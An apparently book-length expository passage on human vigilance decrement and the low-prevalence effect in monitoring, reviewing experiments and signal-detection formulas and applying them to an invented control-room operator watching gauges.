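McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and compared the first and last parts of a visual task. The criterion rose, lapses became more frequent, and sensitivity fell. The result seemed to partly support each side of the old dispute.

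Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, then applied the same method to existing data from 553 people who had done the arrow task. The criterion and the lapse rate changed, but sensitivity did not. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to hold a standard in memory, and that this memory, rather than their perception, had become less accurate. This would agree with Parasuraman's experiments.

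Later evidence casts doubt on the memory explanation. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged whether the gap between two small marks was wider than a set limit, which they presumably had to remember. The marks appeared in visual noise 40 times a minute, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the researchers found decisive evidence against such a loss. People's criterion for answering "yes" rose, they lapsed more often, and they became less likely to guess "yes" when they lapsed. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and found that the loss of sensitivity it reported came from fitting an unsuitable model to the data.

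Experiments at the University of California, Santa Barbara, show how much the form of the response can affect the result. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 2025) showed 56 people a stream of images and asked them to respond when one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Detections and sensitivity (d′) fell, and the criterion rose. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, 2026) asked people to label every image "short" or "long". The criterion rose again, but d′ did not change.

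Labelling every image makes some lapses visible, because a person who stops attending may give no answer. In the 2025 version, silence counted as "short", so lapses could have lowered d′, as the table at the start of this section illustrates. But the images in the later experiment also changed about half as often, and the slower pace may have protected sensitivity. Missing answers became more common in the later experiment, but the researchers found that these did not drive the criterion up.

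### A task with numbers on a screen

Most of these experiments used faint lights, sounds or shapes, while control room operators mostly read numbers and graphs. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine watching a computer network for malicious activity. Four three-digit readings appeared every 1.5 seconds. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, so people had to judge the average of all four. One set in five was malicious.

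The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session for 180 people. Hits and false alarms hardly changed. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became slightly better at estimating the average, and the two effects partly cancelled out. The criterion did not move. The researchers had told participants that normal values were generally below 500 and malicious ones above it, and think this fixed, easily remembered number may have kept the criterion steady.

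A twelve-minute task with a signal every few seconds is very different from a quiet night shift. In an earlier experiment with digits, at most 2% of events were signals, and the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Rarer signals may explain some of the difference between the two results, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

*The vigilance decrement*, the 2025 review of 75 years of research, concludes that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of scarce false alarms, lapses or guessing, but that it is unwarranted to reject such losses in every situation. The authors want researchers to sort tasks again into those that reduce sensitivity and those that do not, using methods that avoid the artefacts. This seems right, though the evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses is now much stronger than the evidence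 for lost sensitivity. The smooth-clock results, including those from forced-choice tests, remain the hardest to explain by a change in criterion.

### What would help the operator

Two level gauges on the invented solvent vessel differ by six points after six hours, and the operator does nothing. If she can no longer tell a real gap from ordinary metering error, she needs a clearer display, such as a single line showing the difference between the gauges. Making the gap more obvious would raise her sensitivity whether or not it had declined during the watch, but it would do little if she was not looking.

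If she sees the gap but decides it isn't worth a phone call, she needs a lower threshold for calling a colleague. The shift team could agree in advance that anyone who sees a gap of four points will call maintenance. The network task gives some reason to hope that a stated number would keep her criterion from drifting, although nobody has shown this over a whole shift. A lower threshold would also lead to more needless calls. In the earlier example, lowering c from 0.82 back to 0.33 would catch 15 more drifts in 100 but raise 17 more false alarms in 500 healthy traces. In a real plant, where faults are far rarer, there would be many more needless calls for each extra fault caught.

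If her attention has lapsed, neither the clearer line nor the agreed number will help until the lapse ends. Something has to bring her attention back, such as a sound, a colleague's question or a telephone call like the one in Mackworth's experiment. The gap between the gauges will still be there when she looks again, so a short lapse delays her by only a few minutes.

Instructors could put faults of different sizes into simulator sessions to find out what kind of help a crew needs. Operators who miss only the small faults may need a clearer display or a lower threshold for reporting, and their false alarms would help show which. If they also miss obvious faults, their attention has probably lapsed.

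## Why attention fails when little happens

An operator who misses an obvious fault has probably stopped attending to the display. The experiments that detect such lapses don't show what causes them, but psychologists have proposed several explanations. The operator may have grown drowsy, used up a limited supply of attention, or started doing the job automatically. Her thoughts may have drifted because her control over them weakened, or because other things began to seem more worth thinking about. More than one of these explanations could apply on the same shift, but they lead to different advice, especially on whether extra work would improve her performance or make it worse.

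### Falling arousal

Researchers traditionally regarded watching a display as tedious but undemanding. On this view, people need varied stimulation to stay alert. A monotonous display provides too little, so their arousal, the general readiness of brain and body to respond, falls and they detect fewer signals.

*Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) links arousal to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that supplies the chemical noradrenaline. People perform best when its activity is moderate, becoming disengaged if it is too low and easily distracted if it is too high.

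If this account is right, anything that raises arousal should help, even if it makes the task no easier. Esterman and Rothlein cite an experiment in which the threat of an electric shock improved sustained attention and made it less erratic. They also describe studies that used pupil size as a rough measure of arousal. Pupils were small before trials on which people's minds wandered and larger when something external had distracted them. Responses were slow in both states, and the pupil measures also tracked the decline over the session.

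Stimulants help some animals too. *The vigilance decrement* describes experiments in which nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed the decline in vigilance in rats. Jumping spiders' detection rate fell from 57% to 40% over about 12 minutes, while humans' fell from 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Dolphins kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time.

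The effect of event rate is harder to explain. People usually do worse when events come faster, even though more events should provide more stimulation. Jane Mackworth suggested in the late 1960s that the brain also habituates, responding less and less to an event that keeps repeating. Michael Posner combined the two ideas in 1975, proposing that frequent events dull the brain's response to that kind of event, while infrequent ones lower general alertness. His evidence was loose, because he relied on a graph that combined detections from a visual experiment with brain responses from a separate experiment on sounds. If he was right, though, falling arousal matters more in a quiet control room than in most laboratory tasks.

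### A limited supply of attention

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard mental work. The observer has to keep judging events without a rest, which uses up attentional resources faster than the brain can replenish them. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that these resources are the executive processes that direct thought, not willpower. They link these processes closely to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

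Resource theory predicts a steeper decline when events come quickly or people have to compare them with something in memory. It also predicts that people need rest to recover and that a reward will not prevent the decline. The event-rate experiments, Parasuraman's memory tasks and the benefits of breaks at Fort Bliss all fit the theory. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still calls it the dominant explanation.

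Nobody has established what the resource is, however. Without an independent measure of it, researchers can easily argue in a circle, inferring from a decline that people have run out of resources and then using this to explain the decline. Researchers have tried to find such a measure in blood flow to the brain and, among grid operators, in brain oxygen levels. Esterman and Rothlein also point out that easier tasks sometimes produce a greater decline, which is hard for the theory to explain.

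The newer work on sensitivity creates another problem for the theory. In Fraulini and colleagues' description of it, sensitivity (d′) falls because resources run down. The demanding task in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* should therefore have reduced sensitivity, but it did not. Depletion could cause lapses instead, but accepting that would mean giving up one of the theory's clearer predictions.

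### Doing the job without thinking

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues argued that when signals are far apart and every event needs the same response, people stop directing effort at the task and carry on automatically. They called this "mindlessness". It differs from drowsiness because a person can be wide awake and still pay no attention to what she is doing.

A task introduced in 1997 was designed to encourage absent-minded responding. People see a stream of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, and anyone who stops thinking about the task will press for the 3 as well. People who reported more absent-minded mistakes in everyday life made more errors, as did people with brain injuries.

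If people withdraw their effort, they should find the work easy and think about it little. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) with 64 students, who acted as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Each student sat alone in a soundproof chamber for 50 minutes, with no watch or phone and no idea how long the session would last. Every three seconds, a "part" appeared for a fifth of a second. A good part was a large dot with a smaller dot on each side, both one centimetre from the middle. One part in twenty was damaged, with one of the small dots half a centimetre further out.

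Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, as in a traditional vigilance task. The other half pressed for good parts and did not press for damaged ones, as in Robertson's task. Afterwards, 16 students in each group rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The rest filled in a questionnaire about stress before and after the session. Another 64 students sorted playing cards by suit for four minutes and answered the same questionnaires, to check that the questionnaires could detect an easier task.

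Detections fell over time in both groups of inspectors. The two groups rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale, while the card sorters rated theirs near the lower end. Both groups also ended up more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters. They worried more about their performance than they had at the start, by 0.83 standard deviations in the traditional task and 0.69 in the other, which makes it unlikely that they had stopped thinking about the job.

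The result does not show that resources ran out, though. Forcing oneself to watch dots for 50 minutes may feel demanding because it is dull, and boredom would also explain low engagement. Only 16 people per group rated their workload, and each did so once, at the end, so someone who worked hard for most of the session and did the rest mindlessly could still have called it exhausting. The card sorters worked for less than a tenth as long, so the comparison does not separate the difficulty of watching from its duration.

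The group that pressed for good parts had a smaller decline, even though their task was supposed to encourage mindlessness. But they also wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group. Not pressing counted as detecting damage, so a student who missed some presses would "detect" some damaged parts by accident. The smaller decline is therefore weak evidence that this group was more attentive.

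Robertson's digit task has a similar weakness. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 2024 study in which Bedi and colleagues linked errors on the task to a general readiness to press. They considered the digits too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good test of vigilance.

### Wandering thoughts

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015. They assumed that people's attention naturally tends towards their own thoughts, and that keeping it on a task takes executive control. In their account, this control weakens as the task goes on, so less attention goes to the display even though the total amount stays the same.

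If they are right, people should report more unrelated thoughts as their detection gets worse, and should have attention to spare if something restores their control. Experimenters can test the first prediction by interrupting people at intervals to ask what they are thinking about. Esterman and Rothlein report that these answers match performance. Brain scans are also consistent with the prediction. During lapses, activity rises in the default mode network, a group of brain regions associated with inward thought, and falls in regions that direct attention outwards.

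This evidence explains moment-to-moment changes in attention better than the decline over a shift. Esterman and Rothlein note that people swing between steady and erratic periods within a session, and that these swings are largely independent of the overall decline. A lapse caused by mind-wandering could therefore come in the first ten minutes of a shift or in the fifth hour.

It also matters whether people let their minds wander on purpose. In one study that Esterman and Rothlein cite, harder tasks reduced deliberate mind-wandering but increased the unintentional kind. An operator with nothing to do may choose to plan her weekend, and could stop if she had a reason to. An overloaded operator's mind may wander without her noticing. Making the work harder could therefore help the first operator but harm the second.

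### The cost of not doing something else

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed that attention drifts because watching competes with other mental activities, not because a mental resource runs out. People can use the mental processes that control thought for only a few things at once, so using them to watch a gauge leaves less capacity to plan, daydream or talk. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost of watching. As that cost rises relative to the benefit of watching, watching feels more effortful and people devote less attention to it.

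On this account, a good enough reason to concentrate should restore performance at once, without a rest. Hopstaken and colleagues found something close to this. Over two hours, people's performance fell and their pupils responded less to events, but both recovered when the experimenters offered a reward. A depleted resource seems unlikely to return so quickly, unless people had been holding some of it back.

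Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) ran a more direct test in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. They had found earlier that paying people improved their performance throughout a session but did not prevent the decline. That seemed to support depletion, but when each mistake costs a little money, the amount still at stake shrinks as the session goes on, and so does the reason to concentrate.

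The new experiments kept the stakes constant. People watched photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds, pressing a key for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. They started with $18. In one version, each press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, a single mountain with a green outline would appear at an unknown point, and pressing for it would cost the full $18. It always appeared after ten minutes, and the analysis covered only the time before it.

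| People | First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 17 | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 18 | No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 18 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

When people had already done the task once, the threat of a large loss removed the decline in all three groups that faced it. In the first session, one group declined sharply under the threat, and another showed no reliable decline. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar task may place extra demands on people, so depletion may still explain some of the decline.

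The large loss might also have worked by raising arousal, as the threat of a shock does, and a ten-minute session is much shorter than a shift. Still, these results count against the idea that the decline happens simply because resources run out. An operator on a quiet night also faces a constant risk, that the plant will fail, but she may not feel it as keenly as a student feels the risk of losing $18 in the next few minutes.

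In a mathematical model by Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, people experience the drawbacks of sustained attention as fatigue and boredom. *Attention when you need* (2025) also models these drawbacks and shows that less than full attention can be the best policy. That policy may be best for the operator but bad for the plant, because the operator bears the effort of watching while other people may bear the consequences of a missed fault.

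The theory can be as hard to disprove as depletion, because almost any decline fits if one can say afterwards that daydreaming had become more attractive. *The economics of cognitive effort* (2013), a commentary on Kurzban's proposal, warned that some of its predictions may be untestable without methods from behavioural economics, such as measuring how much money a person would give up to avoid a demanding task.

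### Models that calculate each kind of failure

Part of the problem is that these theories rarely predict how large a decline should be. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion "at best a qualitative and vague model". Researchers including McCarley, who applied the S-shaped curves to vigilance with Yamani, have turned to models that calculate the probability of each response.

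*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* gives an example. On each trial, a mark appeared on a screen, and people judged whether its position came from a narrow or a wide spread around the middle. The model assumes that an attentive observer estimates the position and compares it with a cutoff on each side, and that an inattentive observer guesses. For a judgment with "yes" and "no" answers, the general form is:

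P(yes) = (1 − λ) × P(yes when attending) + λ × g

Here λ is the lapse rate and g is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. Sensitivity and the criterion determine the answers while the observer is attending. The researchers let all four quantities change between blocks of trials and looked for the values that best matched people's responses.

An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose an operator detects 84% of drifting sensors and wrongly reports 5% of healthy ones whenever she is attending, which gives a d′ of 2.64. Only her lapses and guesses change:

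| | Lapses (λ) | "Yes" guesses (g) | Hits | False alarms | d′ by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 20% | 78% | 6.5% | 2.27 |
| Late | 20% | 10% | 69% | 6.0% | 2.06 |

Her hit rate falls by nine points while her false-alarm rate hardly changes, so the usual formula gives a lower estimate of sensitivity. With the model, the change can be explained by lapses and guessing if the data contain enough information to separate them.

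In the experiment with the marks, detections fell over time. In the fitted model, this decline came from a stricter criterion, more lapses and a change in how people guessed. Theorists have to explain these changes, but the results do not show which theory is right, because drowsiness, depletion and daydreaming could all produce lapses. Curley and Morris go further in *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task* by modelling "microlapses", brief interruptions in effortful thinking, in tasks that make different demands on memory.

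The stricter criterion may have another cause. *The vigilance decrement* describes Craig's proposal that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. His 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported it. In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) found that hits fell on two vigilance tasks while people responded faster and correctly rejected more non-signals. Fatigue should not make people faster and better at rejecting non-signals. Carson and colleagues suspect a mixture of fatigue, learning and fading memory.

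### Dull displays or automation

Most of this evidence comes from people watching dots, digits and photographs. Peter Hancock considers the decline in attention mostly a product of the laboratory. He argued in 2013 that the displays are boring and that observers cannot control what they watch or what happens next. If he is right, better displays and more freedom to act should remove much of the decline.

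Warm had already given an answer in a 1996 chapter he co-wrote with Hancock. It argued that as machines take over the active control of a system, the operator becomes a monitor, however good the display. If so, the boredom and loss of control that Hancock describes would occur at work as well as in the laboratory.

Two experiments from Warm's circle support Hancock's view of the value of acting. In 2005, Gunn, Warm and colleagues found that people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about half an hour. In a follow-up two years later, participants who detected a threat could use the mouse to destroy it, and the decline disappeared. Warm's point remains serious, though, because automation tends to remove this kind of action, and a clearer screen does not give operators anything to do if the control loops already act for them.

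### Whether extra work would help

If watching exhausts people, a second task should make them worse at it because both tasks draw on the same limited supply of attention. But some extra activity should help if they are bored, by keeping them alert and making their minds less likely to wander.

The best evidence for exhaustion is that the decline is steeper when a task puts more load on working memory. Esterman and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect, and Helton and Russell treat it as central to resource theory. Mackworth's observers also did worse overall while waiting for a telephone message. Grier's workload ratings are weaker evidence, because boredom could have raised them too.

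Boredom fits better with the findings on Jenkins's brief interruptions, on drone operators who could act on what they detected, and on tired people who recovered when offered a reward. The reward finding is especially strong evidence because people recovered without rest or an easier task. But it doesn't show that every extra duty would help, since a tedious one offers no such incentive.

These findings are compatible if the kind of extra work matters more than the amount. A short call may wake an operator up without making her hold anything in memory for long. Writing a complicated switching order will also keep her awake, but it takes her eyes off the gauges and occupies the mental processes she needs to compare them. On the invented solvent vessel, a useful extra duty might be to read both level gauges aloud to a field operator once an hour. This would break up the monotony and make her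 open the page that shows the drift.

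## How the rarity of faults raises the miss rate

An operator who reads out both level gauges every hour will almost always find that they agree. After thousands of matching pairs, she has some reason to treat a small gap between them as metering error. People miss a larger share of signals when prevalence, the share of inspected cases that are signals, is low. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is separate from the vigilance decrement because it doesn't depend on time on task. An operator who knows that faults are rare can dismiss one in the first minute of her shift.

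### The best criterion for a rare fault

Some of this caution is rational. Suppose an operator looks at a reading and has to decide whether to report a fault. If she reports one, she gains the value of a hit or pays the cost of a false alarm. If she stays silent, she gains the value of a correct rejection or pays the cost of a miss. Reporting is the better choice on average when:

P(fault, given the evidence) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(no fault, given the evidence) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

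Let p be the prevalence of faults. The odds of a fault before she looks are p ÷ (1 − p). To get the odds after she looks, multiply by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Rearranging then gives Gawron's formula for the best criterion, β*, which is the lowest likelihood ratio at which she should report:

β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

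If the two bell curves have equal widths, the matching criterion is c = ln β* ÷ d′, and the expected rates are:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The table shows the results for a d′ of 2 and equal payoffs, which make the second bracket in the formula 1.

| Prevalence of faults | β* | c | Hits | False alarms |
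|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

In the last row, the best possible observer reports only about one fault in 140, because someone who never reported anything would be right 99.9% of the time, and an observer with this sensitivity can hardly do better. With a clearer signal, a d′ of 4 instead of 2, the best possible observer would report 61% of faults at the same prevalence of 0.1%.

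### What a miss costs the plant and the operator

If hits and misses together matter 1,000 times as much in a real plant as correct rejections and false alarms together, then at a prevalence of 0.1%, β* returns to about 1 and the hit rate to 84%. The false alarm rate also returns to 16%, so the operator makes about 190 needless reports for every fault she catches. That may be worthwhile if a miss could destroy the plant.

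The operator's incentives can differ greatly from the plant's. Each needless call at 3 a.m. brings out a technician who finds nothing and remembers that she called. A miss often has no consequences for her, because an interlock trips the pump or the day shift finds the problem. If a miss matters only a tenth as much to her as to the plant, the factor of 1,000 becomes 100 and her best hit rate falls to 44%, so she would miss more than half of the faults by following her own interests. These numbers are invented, but managers who question every needless call and seldom hear about missed faults will push operators toward missing more of them.

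*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the prevalence effect in the laboratory. Operators would need a similar reward, such as a manager's thanks for a reasonable call that turns out to be needless.

### Searches for rare targets

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look through a picture for a target and say whether it is there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

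A stricter criterion explains only part of the rise in misses, because people also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which targets appeared in 10% of pictures. In 76% of the misses, people had never looked directly at the target. The formula for β* does not cover these misses because it assumes that the observer has examined the evidence.

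Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often saw the target but pressed "no" too quickly, and could catch the mistake if they had a chance to correct their last answer. But later experiments found a large effect of rarity even when people could change their answers. Haste may therefore not explain most misses, and rarity could still matter to an operator who has minutes to think.

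An individual target can be rare even when targets in general are not. A baggage-screening game contained 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may also have been harder to recognise.

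Professionals show the effect at work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

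Time on task probably does not explain this, since the radiologists did better in a long, concentrated session. But prevalence was not the only difference. In the laboratory they knew they were in a study, and a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests. That alone could have made them more willing to report cancer. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but this difference could have been chance.

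### Road hazards and feedback

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, kept the task the same and changed only how often hazards appeared. They showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard camera clips that each lasted a third of a second. The drivers said whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly, and then learned whether they were right. Each driver did two sessions of about half an hour on different days.

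| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |

The drivers' miss rate more than doubled when hazards were rare, but they could tell hazards from harmless scenes about as well as when hazards were common. The rare condition contained only 20 hazards, so drivers had much less practice with them. To check whether this mattered, the researchers looked at just the first 40 clips of the other session, which contained about 20 hazards. Drivers missed 18.9% of those hazards, so lack of practice does not explain the result.

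The drivers were still more willing to report a hazard than an ideal observer would be. With a d′ of 2.53 and equal payoffs, the best criterion at 4% prevalence is about 1.26, which would miss half of the hazards. Perhaps the drivers cared more about misses than about false alarms, or never fully adjusted to how rare the hazards were.

In another experiment, a new group of drivers could change each answer before moving on. They still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones, so hasty key presses were not the main problem. In a further experiment with lower rates, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Half of these drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it made no reliable difference. Kosovicheva and colleagues contrast this with some vigilance tasks, in which telling people to try harder may reduce the decline in performance.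 However, each group had only 16 drivers and each 1% session had only five hazards, so a modest benefit from the warning could have gone undetected.

Feedback affected the miss rate much more than the warning did. When the researchers stopped telling drivers whether each answer was right, drivers missed about the same share of hazards when hazards were rare (26.6%) as when they were common (23.6%). When drivers were told only about the hazards they had missed, they missed 25.6% when hazards were rare and 16.1% when they were common.

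When hazards are rare, most feedback confirms that "no" was the right answer, which probably makes people say "no" more readily. Without feedback, people can instead become more willing to say "yes". Kosovicheva and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple, and began to call ambiguous patches blue as blue ones became rare.

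Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same influence of feedback in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a low prevalence of 1% to 30% and a medium prevalence of 40% to 60%. At low prevalence, the criterion for reporting a target was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Feedback after every answer increased this shift in criterion by almost one standard deviation. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

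The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect for jobs without such feedback.

Operators find out about nearly every false alarm, because someone investigates and finds nothing wrong, but they may never find out about a miss if the equipment recovers or another shift fixes the fault. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect something similar happens to drivers, who notice each time they brake for nothing. None of their experiments gave feedback on false alarms alone, which would have been the closest match to a control room.

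### Displays that never stop changing

In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) used a task closer to control-room monitoring than accepting or rejecting separate pictures. In their first experiment, 44 students watched 35 disks that kept changing colour and pressed a key whenever one turned a particular green, which it held for two seconds. One 15-minute session had 60 targets and another had 10. Students missed a larger share of targets and responded more slowly in the session with 10.

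People might miss more targets in a quiet session because they are less alert. To test this, Chan and Chan had 30 students watch for two kinds of target at once, green bars and vertical bars. In each session, one kind appeared 60 times and the other 10 times. Students missed each kind more often when it was the rare one. Since both kinds appeared in the same session, neither low alertness nor time on task can explain the difference. In a control room, frequent pump trips may keep an operator busy without making her better at noticing a drifting sensor.

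A later experiment measured alertness directly by adding seven brief screen flashes to each session. Students missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but they detected the flashes about equally well in both conditions. Seven flashes are too few to rule out a small difference in alertness, so the experiment with two kinds of target is stronger evidence.

In one version of a task by Becker and colleagues, people watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a target letter among similar shapes. In another version, the shapes stayed still and a new picture appeared every six seconds. A target was present in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods. The analysis covered 193 people, each of whom did one version at one prevalence.

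Across both versions, people detected 48.4% of targets at the higher prevalence and 43.5% at the lower. The effect was about the same size whether the shapes moved or not, even though there was no search to end when they moved. That is hard to explain if people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too soon. Becker and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, an object has to look more like a target before people examine it at all.

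The difference of five percentage points is small compared with the one for road hazards, but the two prevalences were closer together and people received no feedback. Both would be expected to shrink the effect. The overall detection rate is more worrying, because people found only 37.3% of targets that were both rare and moving. Most of the moving targets they found were near the upper middle of the screen, as if they had watched one area and waited for targets to pass through it. An operator who watches one favourite screen would similarly miss faults elsewhere, however common those faults were.

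A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but neither Chan and Chan nor Becker and colleagues found reliably fewer when targets were rare. People made few false alarms on the moving displays at either prevalence, so a drop would have been hard to detect. These experiments show that people monitoring continuously miss targets more often when they are rare, but it remains unclear whether a stricter criterion is the cause.

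### Labelling rare cells

A second opinion can fail to catch a missed fault if everyone has the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students decided whether pictures showed cancerous "blast" cells or other white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority tends to be wrong when each voter is wrong more often than right.

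These students received no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but the researchers had told them how many blast cells to expect. A strong effect therefore does not require feedback. Experienced operators already know that most odd readings are harmless, even if nobody scores their decisions.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images that the 290 participants saw were unlabelled and came with no feedback, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The other third had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on them. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others.

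On the unlabelled images, people with the balanced feedback missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms. The feedback may have made them expect more blast cells, but it also made blast cells more common overall. Across all the images, the share rose from 20% to 30%, which could account for part of the improvement. (Bursts of frequent targets with feedback have a similar benefit and a similar cost in false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes.)

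Some participants gave a probability instead of answering yes or no. Their probabilities were systematically too low when blast cells were rare in the feedback. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, and then to correct the average of nine people. After both corrections, the groups of nine missed about 9% of blast cells, with about 3% false alarms. Groups of nine who voted yes or no under the same feedback missed 28%. The participants' judgments contained enough information to find most of the blast cells, but much of it was lost when they answered only yes or no. Neural networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blast cells, so software can learn the same bias.

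A control room crew can avoid the problem with voting by letting any one member raise a concern. Two operators will then catch more faults than either would alone, but they will also raise more false alarms. They gain less when both miss the same faint faults.

### Faults rarer than any experiment

Caruso and colleagues found that most low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened. Even that rate is probably high compared with those of many plant faults. Suppose the level sensor on the solvent vessel drifts once in five years and each drift lasts six hours. If operators compare the two gauges every hour, about one comparison in 7,300 will involve a drifting sensor. With a d′ of 2 and equal payoffs, an ideal observer would report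 a fault in only 0.03% of the comparisons that involve drift. Nobody has tested people at such a low rate for long enough to know whether they become this reluctant to report faults. The drivers' criterion moved less than an ideal observer's would have, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

A lasting fault also gives the operator more than one chance to detect it. If she could combine four independent comparisons, each with a d′ of 2, her d′ would double to 4, and at the same prevalence her best hit rate would rise to about 41%. Hourly comparisons of the same two gauges are not independent, because a calibration error would affect all of them. But if she writes down the gap each hour, a steady increase from one point to six is much harder to dismiss than a single reading.

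Rarity cannot explain every missed fault. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck so often that the supervisors had good reason to expect it to stick again, and a different criterion for judging that something was wrong would not have helped them while the gauge's display window was hidden. The prevalence effect is more likely to explain missed failures of highly reliable automation, because an operator may go years without seeing one.

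The formula is of little use for faults that have never happened at the plant, because nobody knows their prevalence or what evidence they would produce. Most experiments also tell people exactly what to look for. The experiment with road clips was more open-ended, because drivers knew that hazards would not be limited to the examples they had seen, and the prevalence effect was still large.

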